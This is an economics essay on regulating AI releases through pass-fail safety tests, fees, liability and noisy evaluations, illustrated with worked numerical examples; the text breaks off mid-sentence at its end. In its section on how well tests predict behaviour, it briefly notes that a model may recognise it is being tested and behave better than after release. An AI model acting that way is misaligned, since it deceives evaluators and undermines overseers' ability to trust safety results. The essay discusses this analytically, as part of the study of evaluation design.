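A charge for residual harm closes the gap. If the developer must meet the mark of 3 and also pay a fee of 3 to release, it releases only if its revenue is at least 7.5. A flat fee is enough because the mark already sets the level of effort. A charge equal to the actual expected harm, 12 − 3*s*, would make the mark unnecessary, because the developer would then minimise the same sum as society.

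Without a charge, the regulator can narrow the gap with a stricter mark. A mark of 4 eliminates residual harm, so the developer releases exactly the models that are worth releasing for society. But each release then costs 8 in effort, compared with a combined 7.5 in effort and harm before. The table compares the rules, assuming revenue is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 20.

| Rule | Developer releases from revenue of | Society wants release, at that effort, from | Average social payoff |
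|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 0 | 12 | −2 |
| Mark of 3 | 4.5 | 7.5 | 3.68 |
| Mark of 3.42 | 5.85 | 7.59 | 3.78 |
| Mark of 4 | 8 | 8 | 3.60 |
| Mark of 3 and a fee of 3 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 3.91 |

A mark of 4 produces perfect agreement about releases but a lower average payoff than a mark of 3, which lets through some harmful releases. The best mark without a fee is about 3.42. Raising the mark slightly above 3 stops some releases that would each have lost society almost 3, and the extra effort it requires costs only slightly more than the harm that effort prevents.

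Benefits to users have the opposite effect. If other people gain *g* from a release, it is socially worthwhile once revenue reaches 7.5 − *g*. With *g* = 3, the gap disappears and the pass mark of 3 is enough by itself. With *g* = 5, a release is worthwhile at revenue of 2.5, but the developer still releases only at 4.5, so there are too few releases. A fee of 3 would make this worse, and the right policy would be a subsidy of 2. Whether a gate leads to too many or too few releases depends on whether the residual harm exceeds the gains that the developer cannot turn into revenue. Users of AI services may well gain more than they pay, so a gate will not necessarily lead to too many releases.

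The pass mark should be lower if safety measures make the model less useful, for instance by making it refuse legitimate requests. If each unit of effort reduces the benefit to users by 0.5, the best level of effort falls from 3 to 2.5.

### Careful drivers who drive too much

The negligence rule in accident law works much like a pass mark. People who cause an accident pay for the damage only if they took less than due care, a standard set by the courts. Under strict liability, they pay however careful they were. Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, showed that negligence can induce people to take due care but leaves them doing too much of the risky activity. A driver who obeys every rule of the road still exposes pedestrians to some risk. Since he will not have to pay if an accident happens, he may go for a drive "on a mere whim" even if the risk to others outweighs his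 enjoyment. *Negligence and Insufficient Activity* points out that courts do not ask whether he should have driven fewer miles.

In Shavell's model, expected losses equal the level of activity multiplied by the expected loss per unit of activity, which falls with care. Under negligence, a driver adds miles until another would bring him no benefit, whereas under strict liability he stops when the benefit of another mile is less than the expected loss from it, which is the socially optimal point. For an AI developer, care corresponds to safety effort and activity to the decision to release.

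Shavell also found counterparts to the stricter mark and the fee. Under fairly weak assumptions, the best standard of due care is higher than the efficient level of care, because the extra care partly offsets the excessive activity and also discourages it. A tax on activity, combined with a negligence rule, could restore efficiency.

Activity causes trouble only because the standard of care omits it, and Shavell notes that people would often choose badly about anything else the standard omits, such as a firm's research into safety technology. AI developers might likewise choose badly about monitoring after release and the number of users if the test covers neither. Courts could in principle include activity in the standard, but they would have to decide how many miles a person ought to drive, which they are hardly competent to do. A safety regulator would have the same difficulty deciding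 how much revenue justifies a release.

Regulating each firm's output would not be enough either, because too many firms would still enter the industry, a point Shavell credits to the economist A. Mitchell Polinsky. Polinsky's *Strict Liability versus Negligence in a Market Setting* analyses how the two rules affect prices and the number of firms. Entry resembles release because both are yes-or-no choices, and a firm that goes ahead imposes its residual harm on others.

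It also matters who is harmed. In Shavell's example, diners who know the risk of food poisoning buy fewer meals because they count their expected loss as part of the price, so a negligence rule leads to the right number of meals. Likewise, if an AI model's users understand the risk to themselves, they will pay less for the model, and *r* will already reflect that harm. The gap in the AI example comes from harm to strangers and to users who underestimate the risk.

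Shavell shows that if victims' behaviour also affects the risk, no liability rule based on losses and care can lead both sides to choose efficiently. A footnote extends this result to yes-or-no choices about whether to undertake an activity. The extension seems right for a rule that has to work whatever people stand to gain, but it can fail for a particular model. For example, a developer with revenue of 20 and a pass mark of 3 makes the right choice without paying for harm.

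American courts sometimes apply strict liability instead, but according to Shavell (2018), only to uncommon activities that are highly dangerous even with reasonable care. He considers the requirement that the activity be uncommon a mistake. An AI model with large residual harm would seem to meet the danger requirement, but the use of such models is quickly becoming common.

### Prices and sanctions

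Cooter's *Prices and Sanctions* (1984) distinguished two ways law can influence behaviour. A price is what people pay for doing something permitted, such as a charge for each tonne of pollution, and a sanction is a penalty for doing something forbidden. Living Economics' summary of the article, *Prices and Sanctions?*, explains that a sanction makes a person's costs jump at the point where behaviour becomes forbidden, while a price causes no such jump. A pass mark backed by a penalty is therefore a sanction, and a charge for residual harm is a price.

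Because of the jump, the exact size of the penalty is fairly unimportant. With a mark of 3, a developer that ignores the mark and releases anyway saves 4.5 in safety effort. Any penalty above 4.5 therefore makes it comply or abandon the release, so raising the penalty from 5 to 500 changes nothing. Lowering the mark from 3 to 2, however, reduces every developer's effort. Living Economics likewise holds that choosing the correct standard may matter more than the level of the penalty.

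But if the authorities catch only one violator in ten, the penalty must exceed 45 rather than 4.5, because developers will weigh it by the chance of being caught. With a smaller penalty, a developer would do better to release an unsafe model and risk being caught. Cooter's *Expressive Law and Economics* adds that people who have internalised a norm feel a psychological penalty for breaking it. Some developers may therefore comply with a pass mark even if the expected penalty is below 4.5, though a regulator would be unwise to rely on that.

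A small error matters less in a charge for harm than in a pass mark. If the charge is 10 percent too low and there is no pass mark, the developer reduces its effort from 3 to 2.7, which raises the sum of cost and harm by only 0.045. To set the charge, a regulator needs a good estimate of the harm, but it does not need to know what safety costs the developer, because the developer compares that cost with the charge when choosing its effort.

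### Developers that cannot pay

A charge for harm looks better than a pass mark so far, because it corrects both effort and release. But liability works only to the extent that a developer can pay and somebody makes it pay. Suppose all the harm in the example comes from a possible disaster that would cost other people 3,000, or $3 billion. Safety effort makes the disaster less likely, and at an effort of 3 its probability is one in a thousand. If the developer has only 1,000 to compensate the victims, it will bear a third of the expected harm.

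With liability alone, this developer chooses an effort of 1 and releases if revenue is at least 3.5. On the same assumption about revenue as before, the average social payoff is 1.86, about half of the 3.68 achieved by a pass mark of 3 without liability. Combining the two raises the average to 3.81, because the developer must still make the effort needed to pass, and partial liability raises the minimum revenue at which it releases from 4.5 to 5.5.

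*A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) assumes that each party knows how much harm an accident would do in its own case, while the regulator knows only how that harm varies across parties and must set one standard for all. Liability makes use of the parties' better knowledge, but it gives them less reason to take care if they lack the assets to pay or if victims may not sue.

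In his numerical example, an accident causes between $10,000 and $100,000 in harm. Without liability, the best standard requires spending $86.12 on care. Liability does better than this standard when parties have $80,000 in assets and a 90 percent chance of being sued, and also when they have $70,000 and a 65 percent chance. The standard does better when assets fall to $60,000 and the chance of a suit falls to 50 percent.

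Combining a standard with liability is better than using either alone in the first two cases, and the standard can then be lower, at $70 and $76. Liability leads most parties to exceed the standard, and the standard makes those that would do the least harm take more care. In the third case liability is too weak to add anything, so the standard stays at $86.12. All parties in this model continue their activity, so it can't be used to study excessive release. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles combine approval with liability in a model of AI regulation.

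A non-technical version, Shavell's *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983), adds administrative costs to the comparison. Courts get involved only after someone has been harmed, while a regulator has to test every model, including the many that would never hurt anyone. Both papers still favour direct regulation for hazards to health and the environment, where losses can exceed a firm's assets and victims may struggle to show who caused them. Some harm from AI probably has these features. For example, the victim of a cyberattack may never find out which model the attacker used, or whether the attacker used one.

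Disputed estimates of risk are a problem for every instrument. Officials setting a tax on release must estimate the harm before it happens. If they put the residual harm at 1 instead of 3, the release threshold for a developer that meets the mark of 3 and pays the tax falls from 7.5 to 5.5. Under liability, a court can assess the damage after it occurs, but the developer must choose its effort beforehand, based on its own beliefs. A developer with ample assets that believes the harm is half its true size will choose an effort of 1.5. The same developer would meet a mark of 3 whatever it believed, as long as it could afford to. In an extension of his model, Shavell similarly found that regulation can correct for parties that underestimate a risk if the regulator knows more about it. If nobody knows much about the risk, as may be true of the most capable AI models, neither a mark nor a tax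 can be set reliably.

### One mark for different developers

A single mark also suits some developers better than others. Suppose one model has harm of 8 − 2*s* and a riskier one has harm of 16 − 4*s*. Their average harm is 12 − 3*s*, as before. The best effort is 2 for the safer model and 4 for the riskier one. If the regulator cannot tell them apart and requires an effort of 3 from both, the developer of the safer model does too much and the developer of the riskier model too little, and society loses 0.5 in each case. In Shavell's model, too, the best uniform standard is the one that would suit a party of average risk.

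The developer of the riskier model could prevent more harm at a reasonable cost, but it has no reason to raise its effort above 3 because doing so earns it nothing. A charge for actual harm would lead both developers to the right effort. That is why Living Economics considers prices especially efficient when compliance costs vary a lot.

A pass mark can partly adjust for such differences if it limits harm instead of prescribing effort. If each model's expected harm is capped at 3, the developer of the safer model needs an effort of 2.5 and the developer of the riskier one needs 3.25. Society's losses fall from 0.5 for each model to about 0.13 for the safer one and 0.28 for the riskier one. Because residual harm is 3 for both models, a single fee of 3 would correct both release decisions. Under the effort mark, that fee would be wrong for both, since residual harm is 2 for the safer model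 and 4 for the riskier one.

A limit on harm requires a test that measures harm, which is harder than checking what a developer has done. Camboni and Carnehl study the choice between tests of inputs, such as investment, and tests of outputs. Input tests encourage investment but do not guarantee a good output. The best pass-fail test in their model combines the two. A candidate can pass by reaching a high standard of output, or by reaching a lower one and showing enough investment. An AI regulator could similarly accept a somewhat weaker test result from a developer that had put specified safeguards in place.

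### Pass-or-fail and graded certificates

A pass mark gives no reward for safety beyond it, but research on certificates suggests that a pass-or-fail rule can still do at least as well as a graded certificate. *Optimal Quality Certification* (Zapechelnyuk, 2020) found that when producers can choose the quality of their products, simple systems, including pass-fail rules, are optimal under standard assumptions for a certifier that wants to maximise consumers' surplus. Under some assumptions, this amounts to maximising average quality. Xiao describes the conditions for the result as fairly restrictive. The result covers only certificates without a random element, and pass-fail rules are optimal only if producers' abilities differ little.

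A small example based on Xiao's model shows how a pass mark can produce higher quality than exact grades. A producer of ability *a* can supply quality *q* at a cost of *q*²/(2*a*), and buyers pay *q* if the certificate reveals it. Ability is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 2. With exact grades, each producer chooses a quality equal to its ability, so the average is 1.5. With a pass mark of 2 and no payment for products that fail, producers can no longer sell something slightly worse for a slightly lower price. The least able producer just breaks even by passing, so all of them supply a quality of 2.

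The advantage disappears if abilities range from 0 to 2. A mark of 2 would then exclude the less able half of the producers, and average quality would be 1 under either system. More generally, Xiao finds that a pass-fail test maximises average quality if there are more producers at higher levels of ability. With costs like those in the example, this is also true if the ablest producer is at most twice as able as the least able. If abilities cluster around a middle value, the best certificate sets a minimum standard and reveals exact quality above it. Exact grades for everyone are best if abilities start at zero and there are fewer producers at higher levels.

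These findings depend on the certifier caring more about quality than the producers do. If it weighed the costs of quality as they do, exact grades would be best. The models fit AI in this respect, because a regulator concerned about external harm wants more safety than developers would choose. But they also assume that buyers pay more for higher quality. A bank choosing a chatbot may not care how much it would help somebody attack a hospital, so a better grade on that risk would earn the developer little or nothing. Blocking release works even if customers don't care about the risk, but grades could still help if the regulator tied a fee to them, for instance by charging developers for the remaining harm from models that pass.

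Augias examines how an institution should select candidates who can make an effort to improve. In his model, pass-fail selection is optimal, even though a cutoff encourages those just below it to improve and discourages everybody above it. Partly random selection would spread the incentive but does no better. This result may not apply to AI regulation, because the institution in his model aims to select the best candidates, and an AI regulator has no fixed number of places to fill.

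Other arguments for coarse certificates apply mainly to voluntary ones. Harbaugh and Rasmusen, in *Coarse Grades*, show that the public may learn more from a pass-fail result than from exact scores, because more firms are willing to take part. This could matter for voluntary government evaluations, but not for a mandatory pre-release test, which a developer can avoid only by not releasing its model.

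DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019), in *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, conclude that simple pass-fail tests are likely to dominate a market in which sellers choose the test, and that a planner acting for society could improve the outcome by raising the standard. If AI developers voluntarily adopt pass-fail rules, their choice is therefore weak evidence that the pass mark is high enough.

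## When the test can be wrong

With an exact test, a developer either meets the pass mark or spends nothing on safety. But real tests can be wrong. A safe model may do badly because of the particular questions the testers chose, and a dangerous one may do well. Expected revenue therefore no longer jumps at the pass mark. Each bit of safety effort slightly improves the developer's chance of passing, so the developer again adjusts its effort in small steps.

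Suppose measured safety equals the developer's effort *s* plus a random error, which follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of *σ*. The model passes if measured safety reaches the mark *m*, which happens with probability Φ((*s* − *m*)/*σ*), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A developer whose effort exactly equals the mark therefore passes half the time. Its expected payoff is *r*Φ((*s* − *m*)/*σ*) − *s*²/2, and it raises its effort until

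(*r*/*σ*)φ((*s* − *m*)/*σ*) = *s*,

where φ is the height of the bell curve. The left side is the revenue that a little more effort can be expected to bring in, and the right side is what that effort costs.

The table uses the same invented figures as before: a mark of 3, harm of 12 − 3*s* and a best effort of 3. Revenue is 20, and the developer gets one try.

| Size of error (*σ*) | Safety effort | Chance of passing | Average social payoff |
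|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 100% | 12.50 |
| 0.5 | 3.84 | 95% | 11.25 |
| 1 | 4 (the maximum) | 84% | 8.83 |
| 3 | 2.64 | 45% | 3.72 |

Developers put in too much effort when the test's errors are small and too little when they are large. With *σ* = 0.5, a developer at the mark can raise its expected revenue by about 16 per unit of extra effort, at a cost of only 3, so it builds in a safety margin. With *σ* = 3, the gain would be only 2.7 per unit, less than the cost, because the result depends largely on luck.

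Revenue now affects effort too. An exact test leads every developer with revenue of at least 4.5 to make an effort of 3, but with *σ* = 3, a developer with revenue of 10 makes an effort of only about 1.1.

### Uncertain legal standards

Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, found the same two tendencies in law. In their model, people choose how careful to be without knowing what standard a court will apply. They may escape liability even if they are careless, which weakens their incentive to take care. But extra care improves their chance of paying nothing, which strengthens that incentive.

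When a standard is uncertain, how much care people take depends partly on how much they lose by narrowly missing it. If courts make violators pay for all the harm they cause, people may take too much care or too little. If violators pay only for the harm beyond what careful behaviour would have caused, a near miss costs almost nothing, and uncertainty can only lead to too little care. An all-or-nothing safety test resembles the first rule, because a developer that narrowly fails loses all its revenue. *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (Craswell and Calfee, 1986) also covers this subject.

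Calfee and Craswell show that people may take too much or too little care even if the court's errors are symmetric around the best level of care. They suggest moving the official standard to compensate. In the AI example with *σ* = 0.5, lowering the mark from 3 to about 2.09 brings effort back to 3 and raises the average social payoff from 11.25 to 11.93.

With *σ* = 3, no mark can raise the developer's effort to 3. Its effort peaks at 2.66, and raising the mark to 4 cuts it to 2.24, because passing becomes too unlikely to justify much work. Calfee and Craswell describe a similar paradox, in which tightening a standard makes compliance worse. A regulator that sees too little effort may therefore need a more accurate test rather than a higher mark.

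They also calculate that, if every violator pays the same fine, the right fine is the harm a little more misbehaviour would cause, divided by how much it would raise the chance of punishment. For a gate, the "fine" is the lost revenue, which depends on the market and not on the regulator. With *σ* = 3, a mark of 3 leads to the right effort only if revenue is about 22.6.

### False passes and false failures

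A test can wrongly pass a dangerous model (a false pass) or wrongly fail a safe one (a false failure). Raising the pass mark reduces false passes but increases false failures. For models that are already finished, the best pass mark under standard decision theory is the score at which the expected gain from releasing the safe models with that score equals the expected loss from releasing the dangerous ones.

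Suppose safe models score 3 on average and dangerous ones 0, with *σ* = 1, and one model in ten is dangerous. If releasing a dangerous model does nine times as much harm as releasing a safe one does good, the best pass mark is 1.5, halfway between the two averages, and the test misclassifies 6.7 percent of each kind of model. If the harm is 900 times the benefit, the best pass mark is about 3.04. Only 0.12 percent of dangerous models then pass, but 51 percent of safe ones fail.

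A more accurate test reduces both errors. With *σ* = 0.5, the best mark in the second case falls to about 1.9. Only 1.3 percent of safe models then fail, and even fewer dangerous ones pass. So where false passes could be catastrophic, developers of safe models get much of the benefit of a more accurate test.

### Who applies

The share of dangerous models among those tested depends on which developers choose to apply. In *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (2025), the regulator chooses a threshold to minimise some combination of the two errors, knowing that the threshold also affects who applies.

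In the AI example, the noisy test attracts a developer that an exact test would deter. With revenue of 4, the developer would abandon the release under an exact test, because meeting the mark of 3 would cost 4.5. Under the noisy test with *σ* = 3, an effort of 0.36 gives it a 19 percent chance of passing and an expected profit of 0.69, while society loses 1.38 on average.

*Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from drug approval. A company can pay $10 million for a trial that leads to approval for 80 percent of effective drugs and 5 percent of ineffective ones. The company knows whether its drug is effective, but the regulator does not. If approval is worth $100 million, a company with an ineffective drug can expect to lose $5 million by running the trial, so it doesn't run it. If approval is worth $1 billion, the same company can expect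 to gain $40 million. If companies then tested 20 ineffective drugs for every effective one, 56 percent of approved drugs would be ineffective.

A trial of a given accuracy keeps bad products out only if the chance that a bad product passes, multiplied by the value of passing, is no more than the cost of applying. Bates and colleagues call a rule that meets this condition incentive-aligned. They prove that if the regulator doesn't know how many applicants have bad products, only such rules give the best worst-case result.

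They apply the condition to three simplified versions of how the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves drugs, assuming that trials cost $50 million in total. The table shows a company's expected profit from testing a drug it knows is a placebo.

| Evidence required | Chance that a placebo passes | Approval worth $1 billion | Approval worth $10 billion | Approval worth $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
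| Success in two trials | 0.0625% | −$49 million | −$44 million | +$13 million |
| Success in one trial, at a stricter level | 0.5% | −$45 million | about zero | +$450 million |
| Success in either of two trials | 4.94% | −$1 million | +$444 million | +$4.9 billion |

The third version is looser than the FDA's usual practice, but the agency approved the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab after one trial gave a statistically significant result and another did not.

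The problem could be worse for AI because a developer that has already trained its model pays only for the test and the delay. If those cost $1 million and a release is worth $1 billion, the false-pass rate must be no higher than 0.1 percent to deter a developer that knows its model is dangerous. A fee for taking the test would deter developers of dangerous models more than developers of safe ones, because dangerous models pass less often. The limit on the false-pass rate matters less if developers don't know how dangerous their models are, since they can't use that knowledge to decide whether to apply.

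Bates and colleagues also offer some support for all-or-nothing decisions. In their scheme, the regulator offers licences that cap the company's profit at a level that depends on the evidence, and the company chooses from all the incentive-aligned ones. In a simple version with one trial, a company maximizing expected profit picks an all-or-nothing licence. If it can gather evidence in several rounds, it no longer bets everything on the first round. *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (2026) extends the framework to experiments that change as results come in.

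A company may also learn about its product as it tests. *Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) models an applicant that pays for research and gains from approval whether or not the product is good. The evaluator gains from approval only if the product is good. Both see the results as they come in, and the applicant continues until it has enough evidence for approval or approval becomes too unlikely to justify more research.

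If research costs nothing and delay does no harm, an evaluator that commits to a standard in advance achieves the best outcome for society, with no false passes or false failures. An applicant that controls the process stops as soon as the evidence is barely good enough, which leads to too many false passes. If research is costly, applicants give up too early under every arrangement, so there are too many false failures. An evaluator that can keep asking for more evidence makes this worse, because it does not pay for the research. Committing to a more lenient standard would be better for both the evaluator and the applicant.

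This is an argument for telling AI developers the pass mark in advance. But Henry and Ottaviani also find that when research costs are high enough, society may do better if the applicant controls the process. They count the applicant's profit as part of social welfare, and their finding may not apply to products that could cause catastrophic harm to outsiders.

### Trying again

A developer whose model fails may retake the test. A model with a 20 percent chance of passing each time has a 67 percent chance of passing at least once in five independent tries, since 1 − 0.8⁵ = 0.67. The chance is lower if the results are positively correlated, for instance because the tries use the same questions.

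Free retries can help or hurt society. With *σ* = 3, a mark of 3 and five free tries, the developer with revenue of 20 cuts its effort from 2.64 to about 2, and its chance of release rises from 45 to 90 percent. The average social payoff rises from 3.72 to 10.6, because society gains a lot from the release even at the lower effort. For the developer with revenue of 4, the chance of release rises from 19 to 72 percent, and society's average loss grows from 1.38 to 4.45.

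A regulator can limit the chance of a false pass across all tries. To keep it at or below 5 percent over five independent tries, the regulator can allow only about a 1 percent chance on each. *Optimizing Social Utility in Sequential Experiments* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) uses a more flexible method based on e-values. An e-value is a score for the evidence from a trial that averages at most 1 if the product falls short of the standard. The regulator multiplies the scores from successive trials and approves the product once the result reaches, say, 20.

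This works like a casino game that does not favour the player. Someone who starts with $1 and keeps betting has at most a one-in-20 chance of ever reaching $20. Likewise, a bad product has at most a 5 percent chance of approval, however many trials the developer runs. A bad result counts against the product in later rounds, whereas a developer that retakes an ordinary test can discard earlier failures.

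In their model, the regulator also refunds part of the trial costs if it approves the product, to encourage developers that are unsure whether their product works. In simulations based on data about antibiotics, this raised social utility by more than 35 percent compared with standard protocols without successive trials. The benefit comes from getting useful products tested, so the result is less relevant to AI models developers are already eager to release.

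### Evidence from clinical trials

Drug trials offer evidence of how companies behave near a threshold. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below 5 percent, meaning that a drug with no effect would produce a result at least that strong less than one time in 20. In *P-hacking in clinical trials and how incentives shape the distribution of results*, Adda, Decker and Ottaviani (2020) analysed 12,621 p-values from 4,977 trials in ClinicalTrials.gov, a public US registry. The p-values were for primary outcomes, the main measures of a drug's success. The trials were in phase II, which usually involves few patients, or phase III, which is larger and matters most for approval.

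Adda and colleagues found no spike in the number of results just past the significance threshold, which we would expect if companies manipulated weak results just enough to reach it. However, in phase III trials by smaller drug companies, the number of results jumped at the threshold and stayed higher beyond it, which suggests that some of these companies did not report results that fell short. The jump for the ten largest companies was not statistically significant. Less important secondary outcomes showed no meaningful jump.

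Companies also reported a much higher share of significant results in phase III (70.6 percent) than in phase II (45.7 percent), while the share for universities and other non-commercial sponsors was about 35 percent in both. Companies may drop drugs that do badly in phase II, which could explain the increase without manipulation. To check this, the researchers matched phase II trials with later trials of the same drug for the same condition and estimated how the early results affected the decision to continue.

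For the ten largest companies, this selection explained all but 3.4 points of the 21.9 percentage point difference between the phases, and the remainder was not statistically significant. For smaller companies, it left 18.4 of 25.8 points unexplained. Adda and colleagues suggest that smaller companies may have more to gain from misreporting and less reputation to lose.

The threshold therefore seems to influence companies' decisions about which drugs to keep testing, and perhaps which results to report, more than it influences results very close to it. Large AI developers also have reputations to protect, but outsiders can check much less of their testing because no comparable public registry lists every test they run.

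Registering a trial before it starts may help. *Preregistration and Credibility of Clinical Trials* (Decker and Ottaviani, 2023), which had not been peer reviewed, examined 4,810 trials from the same registry. The number of results jumped at the 5 percent threshold among trials registered late, but not among those registered in advance. The difference remained when comparing trials by the same sponsor. Sponsors chose when to register, so this does not prove that early registration caused the difference. A similar rule for AI would require developers to register each safety test before running it, which would at least reveal how many times a model had failed.

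### How well tests predict an AI model's behaviour

The error in the AI example is random, so it averages out over many tests. Errors in AI evaluations can also be systematic. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) gives three reasons why traditional evaluations may not correlate well with how a model behaves after release. The tests may not cover every kind of misbehaviour, the prompts may be unlike those that users write, and the model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently.

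If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its measured safety will be too high. Suppose the test is otherwise exact but overstates safety by 1. A developer can then meet a mark of 3 with an effort of 2. Repeating the test does not remove the error, because it is the same each time. A regulator that knew the size of the error could raise the mark to 4, but it would have to observe the model's behaviour outside tests to measure the error, which may differ between models.

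*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* proposes that developers simulate the release with a representative sample of conversations from real use, which should give the model fewer signs that it is being tested. The findings suggest this can help developers predict a new model's behaviour before release. The method seems less suited to rare catastrophes, since a sample of ordinary conversations may not include a request for help with a biological weapon. Testers would still need deliberately difficult prompts for such cases.

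Asking models about themselves is another doubtful test method. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) reports that broad personality questionnaires, such as those for the "Big Five" traits, poorly predict what a model does in a specific task. Questions about the particular behaviour predict it considerably better under the right conditions. But a model's answers may match its behaviour only within the same session, so a tester who relies on them could wrongly conclude that the model will behave safely after release.

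### Who pays for a better test

Esposito and Zhang (2026) argue in *The Benchmark Ceiling* that private producers of AI benchmarks, the standard sets of test questions, spend too little on making them valid. In their model, a benchmark score equals the AI system's true quality plus a systematic error, plus a random error that is divided by the benchmark's validity. Halving validity therefore doubles the random error, which corresponds to doubling *σ* in the example above.

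Developers of better benchmarks invest too little in them because part of the value goes to customers, governments and rival AI developers. Benchmarks also become less valid over time because models learn to answer the easier questions, some questions end up in training data, and AI developers may tailor their models to the format. New questions must be hard enough to distinguish between the best models, and few experts can write them.

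The conclusion about investment follows from the assumption that producers cannot capture the full value. Esposito and Zhang's data on the high pay of expert evaluators support their claim that such experts are scarce, but do not measure how much producers underinvest. Their model also deals with ranking the best AI systems, whereas a safety gate needs questions that separate systems just above the pass mark from those just below it. These questions may stay useful for longer if the mark does not change.

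Some developers would themselves benefit from an accurate test. In the example with one try and *σ* = 3, the developer with revenue of 20 has an expected payoff of 5.6. An exact test would raise this to 15.5, a gain of 9.9, which is slightly more than the 8.8 that society as a whole would gain. The developer with revenue of 4 prefers the noisy test because it would not release its model under an exact test.

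Free retries can also make the first developer prefer a noisy test to an exact one. With five tries at the noisy test, its expected payoff is 16.0, compared with 15.5 under the exact test, because it saves on safety effort and will probably still pass. Society is still better off with the exact test, at 12.5 compared with 10.6. A developer that writes its own tests and can repeat them freely may therefore have little reason to improve them, even if its model is well worth releasing.

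Esposito and Zhang recommend that evaluations have long-term public or quasi-public funding and independent governance. They would make the testing procedures public but keep the questions secret so that developers cannot train models on them. An all-or-nothing safety test could do the same, with a published pass mark and secret questions.

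## Choices and harms that come before the test

A developer makes many decisions before it has a finished model to test. It chooses how far to depart from existing methods, how much safety work to leave to the firms that build on its model, and how carefully to contain the model during training. A release test influences these decisions only to the extent that they change the model's chance of passing. Even if the test gives the correct result for every finished model, the developer may still build the wrong model or cause harm before the test.

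### How novel a model to build

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) studies a developer that chooses how novel its algorithm is, meaning how far its approach departs from the state of the art. Novelty is continuous, since an algorithm can always be slightly more or less novel.

The model has one developer and *N* households. As an algorithm's novelty, ℓ, increases, its benefit to users, *u*(ℓ), rises more and more slowly, while uncertainty about its side effects, *v*(ℓ), rises faster and faster. A side effect can go in either direction and averages zero, but any departure from zero does harm equal to its square, so *v*(ℓ) is also the expected harm per person. The developer suffers the same harm as one household and ignores the harm to others. It charges users the algorithm's full value, so the price offsets their whole benefit.

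The developer adds novelty until

[*u*′(ℓ) − *v*′(ℓ)]*N*² = *f*′(ℓ),

where *f*(ℓ) is the cost of development and a prime marks the effect of a little more novelty. The factor *N*² appears because total revenue and the harm to each person both grow with the square of the number of users. A planner who counts the harm to everybody would stop at

[*u*′(ℓ) − (*N* + 1)*v*′(ℓ)]*N*² = *f*′(ℓ).

The developer's and the planner's conditions for choosing novelty differ by *N*³*v*′(ℓ), the harm that a little more novelty does to the households. The developer would gain this amount by going a little beyond the planner's best level, so it builds something more novel than is best for society.

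An invented example illustrates the size of the gap. It has seven households, *u*(ℓ) = 20√ℓ and *v*(ℓ) = 5ℓ²/8, and omits the cost of development and the factor *N*², which scales everything equally. The developer chooses a novelty of 4, while the planner would choose 1. Society gains 15 at a novelty of 1 and loses 40 at a novelty of 4.

With a perfect gate, a free test reveals the actual harm, and the regulator approves the release only if the total harm is no greater than the benefit. The actual harm is equally likely to be anything from zero to twice its expected value. The developer reduces its novelty from 4 to about 1.59, the highest level at which even the worst possible result would pass. Society now gains 12.6, far better than a loss of 40 but still short of 15. No algorithm fails the test, so an observer who looked only at the results would see a developer that always builds acceptable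 products.

An all-or-nothing safety test doesn't fully align the developer's choices with social welfare because approved algorithms still do some harm, and the developer ignores most of that harm when choosing what to build. Guerreiro and colleagues prove more generally that if the expected harm from approved algorithms increases with novelty, the developer chooses an algorithm that is too novel, even when the regulator controls both the test and the release.

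The analysis also covers a limit on how novel an algorithm can be. If nobody can test an algorithm before releasing it, setting the limit at the planner's preferred level is enough to reach the best outcome, because the developer goes as far as the limit allows. When testing is possible, the limit is no longer enough, since the developer may still test too little and release too much. The right limit is also harder to find, because a planner who can withdraw bad algorithms after a test has less to fear from an unusual one and may want more novelty than the developer would choose.

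### Liability in the first version

Making the developer pay for all the harm to the households solves the problem in the 2023 version. In the example, the developer would then subtract the harm to all eight parties from its revenue, as the planner does, and choose a novelty of 1. It would also make the right decisions about testing and release without the regulator's approval.

Limited liability weakens this remedy. If the developer never has to pay more than its revenue, it may release an untested algorithm too readily, because the harm could exceed what it would have to pay. But once a test has revealed the exact harm, the developer makes the correct release decision. If compensation would use up all its revenue, the developer would earn nothing from the release and still suffer its own share of the harm, so it withdraws the algorithm.

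Guerreiro and colleagues therefore recommend combining mandatory testing with liability. After a test, the developer releases only algorithms whose benefits exceed their total harm. Compensation for these algorithms is always below the limit, so the developer's payoff matches society's, and the developer also chooses the right level of novelty. The only loss comes from testing algorithms that were safe enough to release immediately, and it is small if the test takes up only a small part of the time the algorithm is in use.

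The result depends on the developer being able to lose its entire revenue. In the example, a developer that could lose no more than half would release an algorithm whose total harm was twice its benefit. It would bear harm equal to a quarter of its revenue and keep another quarter as profit. The 2023 version also assumes that a test on a tiny group of users reveals all the harm, which seems optimistic for an AI model that may behave differently when tested.

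### A gate that covers every choice

The next version of the paper, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2025), reaches a much more favourable conclusion about gates. In this version, the developer has already designed its algorithm, so novelty is no longer a choice. The remaining choices are how many people should get the algorithm in a first period and whether to release it to everyone in a second.

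In a two-stage approval process, the regulator first either allows a full release or requires a test and sets the maximum number of participants. After the test, it either allows a full release or orders the developer to withdraw the algorithm. Guerreiro and colleagues show that this process achieves the best outcome for society, even if developers underestimate the risks.

Uncertainty again means the expected harm per person, but society and the developer may estimate it differently. The regulator allows immediate release if the benefit to each user is at least as large as the expected harm that this user's access does to everybody. Otherwise it requires a test. The chance that the test produces useful information is (*μ*/*κ*)^*α*, where *μ* is the test sample (the number of participants) and *κ* is the number needed to make useful information certain. The exponent *α* lies between 0 and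 1, so the first participants add more to this chance than later ones do.

Each participant also causes harm. The planner enlarges the sample until the harm from one more participant equals the value of the better chance of learning, which gives

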